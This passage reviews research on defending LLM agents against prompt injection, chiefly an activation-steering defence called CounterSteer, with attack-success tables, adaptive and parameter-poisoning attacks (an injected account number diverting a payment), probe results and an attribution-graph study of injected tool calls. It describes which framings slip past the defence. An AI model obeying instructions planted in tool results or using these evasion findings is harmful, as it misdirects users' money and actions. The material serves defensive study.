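The team fits a separate direction for each model. For gpt-oss-20b, they planted instructions in the tool results of 24 tasks, each with 24 framings that varied features such as how much authority the text claimed. They split the resulting 576 episodes by whether the model followed the instruction, and derived the direction from the difference between the two groups' average hidden states within each task. The direction generalised only if the user had authorised the document's instructions in some of the episodes.

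The paired episodes differ in how the instruction is framed as well as in whether the model follows it, so the direction may partly reflect how authoritative the text sounds. The paper describes whether the model follows the instruction as the only difference, which seems slightly too strong.

A candidate direction then has to pass several checks. It has to work on a type of framing that was not used to fit it. Subtracting the direction should lower the attack success rate, and adding it should raise it. The agent also has to keep doing its ordinary work, so a direction that makes it refuse to act fails. The team chose the steering strength on development data and ran each final test once, on held-out examples.

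During the reading pass, the software changes the hidden state h of every tool-result token at a few layers (20, 24 and 28 in GLM-4.5-Air):

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − αv) ÷ ‖h − αv‖

Here v is the direction, a vector of length 1, and α is the strength. The formula subtracts α times v from the hidden state h, then rescales the result to h's original length. Suppose h is (3, 4), v is (0, 1) and α is 1.75. Subtracting gives (3, 2.25), which has length 3.75, and rescaling it to length 5 gives (4, 3). The software doesn't edit the user's request or anything the model writes. The edit adds no measurable delay.

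### Evidence that the direction affects obedience

Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air. These increases are the best causal evidence, since random damage rarely makes an attack succeed. No increase was possible on Gemma-4-31B because the attacks already succeeded every time.

The decreases are harder to interpret because subtracting some random directions of the same size stopped every attack. Across the random directions, attack success ranged from 0% to 47.7%. On a separate set of attacks, 2.6% succeeded after the fitted direction was subtracted, compared with 19.1% for a comparable random direction. With only six random directions to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

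Some directions that detect attacks well had no effect on obedience. One "prohibition" direction separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at 29.9%, compared with 30.3% without steering. The direction for the user's role affected obedience on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B, so role confusion may cause obedience in some models and only accompany it in others. When *steering role confusion* tested steering from "tool" towards "user", it also used gpt-oss-20b.

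### Results on five open models

The held-out tests placed attacks in web pages and tool logs. The AgentDojo figures come from 180 of the benchmark's 629 original pairings. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed with the defence on, as a share of the number completed with it off.

| Model | Held-out attacks, undefended | Held-out attacks, defended | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, defended | Ordinary tasks retained |
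|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The held-out ranges exclude two poor results. On Llama, one kind of web-page attack succeeded every time without the defence, and the team found no workable defence strength against it. On GLM, the defence lowered the success rate of one set of multi-turn attacks only from 94.8% to 78.1%.

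With CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, the 14 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded were all in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. In the other 141 cases, no attacks succeeded, compared with 55 without the defence. The team separated out these tasks after looking at the failures, but did so for every defence. The separation is reasonable because an agent told to follow a document's instructions can hardly ignore them.

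How much steering impairs useful work depends on the task. The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b treats unusual typographic spaces and dashes as ordinary ones, and it falls to 85.2% if they count as mistakes. On test questions placed inside steered tool results, accuracy stayed at 91.2% for maths problems but fell from 81.0% to 70.2% for multiple-choice questions.

Steering also made summaries worse. Across four tests, steered responses matched the originals about seven to nine percentage points less often than responses the team regenerated without steering. An assistant might therefore resist the instruction in the supplier's email but summarize the rest slightly less accurately.

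### Attackers who adapt

CounterSteer also gave some protection against attacks that adapt to it. AutoDojo, a system that rewrites injections after trying them on the defended agent, succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3% without the defence. Its success rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama. The warning that Dong and colleagues insert into an agent's reasoning did slightly better than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, where AutoDojo succeeded 14.3% of the time, but much worse on Qwen3-30B, where it succeeded 41.1% of the time.

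Attackers who knew the exact direction and strength of the steering, and could optimise their text through the defended model, succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases. Attackers could also try to write text that produces longer hidden-state vectors, which the same subtraction would rotate less. In one test, making the vectors 25% longer would have restored many attacks, but the best wording the team found lengthened them by only 0.6%.

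The human-written attacks came from the LLMail-Inject contest, where they had beaten the defences. None succeeded in 2,052 attempts against the defended gpt-oss-20b, but only 128 had worked on the undefended model, which makes this result less impressive. The attackers had also written their texts for other models and had no chance to adapt to CounterSteer.

### When the attacker supplies only a value

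Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, and the email gives an attacker's account number. The assistant uses the right tool but sends the money to the attacker, who didn't need to make it start a new action. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) calls this parameter poisoning.

CounterSteer only partly stops this kind of attack. The team tried 24 wordings of it on each of 18 development tasks. At least one wording worked on 13 of the 18 tasks with the defence on, and on all 18 without it. The defence cut the success rate per attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%. When the attacker wanted a different action, the same kind of search over wordings beat the defence on only 3 of 18 tasks.

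The figure of 13 includes every response in which the agent acted on the injected text. The agent reproduced the attacker's exact text on only one task with the defence and three without it, so 13 is a rough measure of how often the attacker would have achieved their goal.

Some of the most successful wordings were bland corrections that claimed little authority. This fits the possibility that the direction partly captures an authoritative style. Subtracting the direction reduced the success of authority-styled attacks by 65% to 79%, but that of plain instructions by only 34%.

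A version of gpt-oss-20b trained with SecAlign to ignore injections failed on only one of the 18 tasks. It had an advantage because its training included the same framings, but the result suggests that training can reduce this weakness.

### A decision that becomes readable as the model writes

The team trained linear probes at several points to find out when the model's activations show whether it will use the attacker's value. Probes on the injected text had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance. Probes at the end of the prompt and on the tokens between the injection and the response scored between 0.447 and 0.526. Once the model was writing the argument, AUROC rose to between 0.824 and 0.903.

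In the successful attacks, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, adopted it, and wrote the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its response. By then, the instruction was part of the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. Steering while the model wrote didn't clearly help. With it, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded instead of 5, and the wording search still succeeded on 11 of 18 tasks.

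A detector that reads the model's internal state before the model answers may therefore pick up the injected text but be unable to predict whether the model will use the value. Jia and colleagues found a similar limit for agents that reason before acting. The CounterSteer result covers only linear probes at the positions tested, so a more complex detector might still find an earlier signal.

The choice of tool can be easier to read in advance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's hidden states at the last prompt token for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the model to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, but attempts to control an argument's value failed. In the main tests, the prompt already contained the start of the tool call, so the model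 only had to write the tool's name next. The contrast may arise partly because hidden states reveal what comes next better than what comes much later.

A detector could instead read the hidden states while the model writes the argument and stop the call before it runs. But the high score at that point may be partly due to the model already writing the attacker's value.

Another option is to check where the value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a monitor outside the model that tracks the source of each argument and restricts which sources may determine it. It could accept a delivery date from the supplier's email but require the account number to come from the company's records. PACT doesn't cover cases where the agent chooses a dangerous tool but fills it with trusted values, or where an argument that may contain outside content includes harmful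 text. The CounterSteer paper recommends adding such checks but doesn't test the combination.

### One injected tool call, feature by feature

In November 2025, a small study by Max Fomin for the security company Zenity examined compliance in much finer detail. Zenity Labs' *Tools of the Trade* used attribution graphs to trace individual injections through Qwen3-1.7B. To build such a graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute whose units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph shows each feature's estimated effect on other features and the next token. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* explains that researchers can check these links by changing a feature's strength and seeing whether the response changes.

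In the first example, a tool result contained an injected request to send an email. Fomin traced part of the pressure to call a tool back to the marker that opened the agent's earlier, legitimate call. The model may have been repeating a pattern of calling a tool after it finishes reasoning, as much as following the injection.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts in the dataset had the same structure and many of the attacks failed. Attacks succeeded more often when the tool result had a very simple format. Putting the result in its own role instead of inside the assistant's turn sharply reduced their success, and with properly defined tools they succeeded 7.5% of the time on average.

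Fomin then studied a successful attack in which a web page led the agent to deposit money. Adding a harmless "title" field to the tool result stopped the deposit. With the field added, a feature that promotes "I" as the first word of the response, often the start of a refusal, fired strongly. Reversing that feature made the model call the tool again, so the feature affected this response.

It is much less clear what activated the feature. Most of its input came from parts of the model that the substitute couldn't explain, and the graph showed little direct influence from the "title" field. Many of the other influential features had no recognisable meaning. In the email example, strengthening two email-related features lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, but reversing them also lowered it, to 45.7%. Since both changes reduced compliance, the cause may just be disruption.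 The study covers a few prompts on one very small model, so it is better as a source of hypotheses about compliance than as evidence of how agents generally behave.
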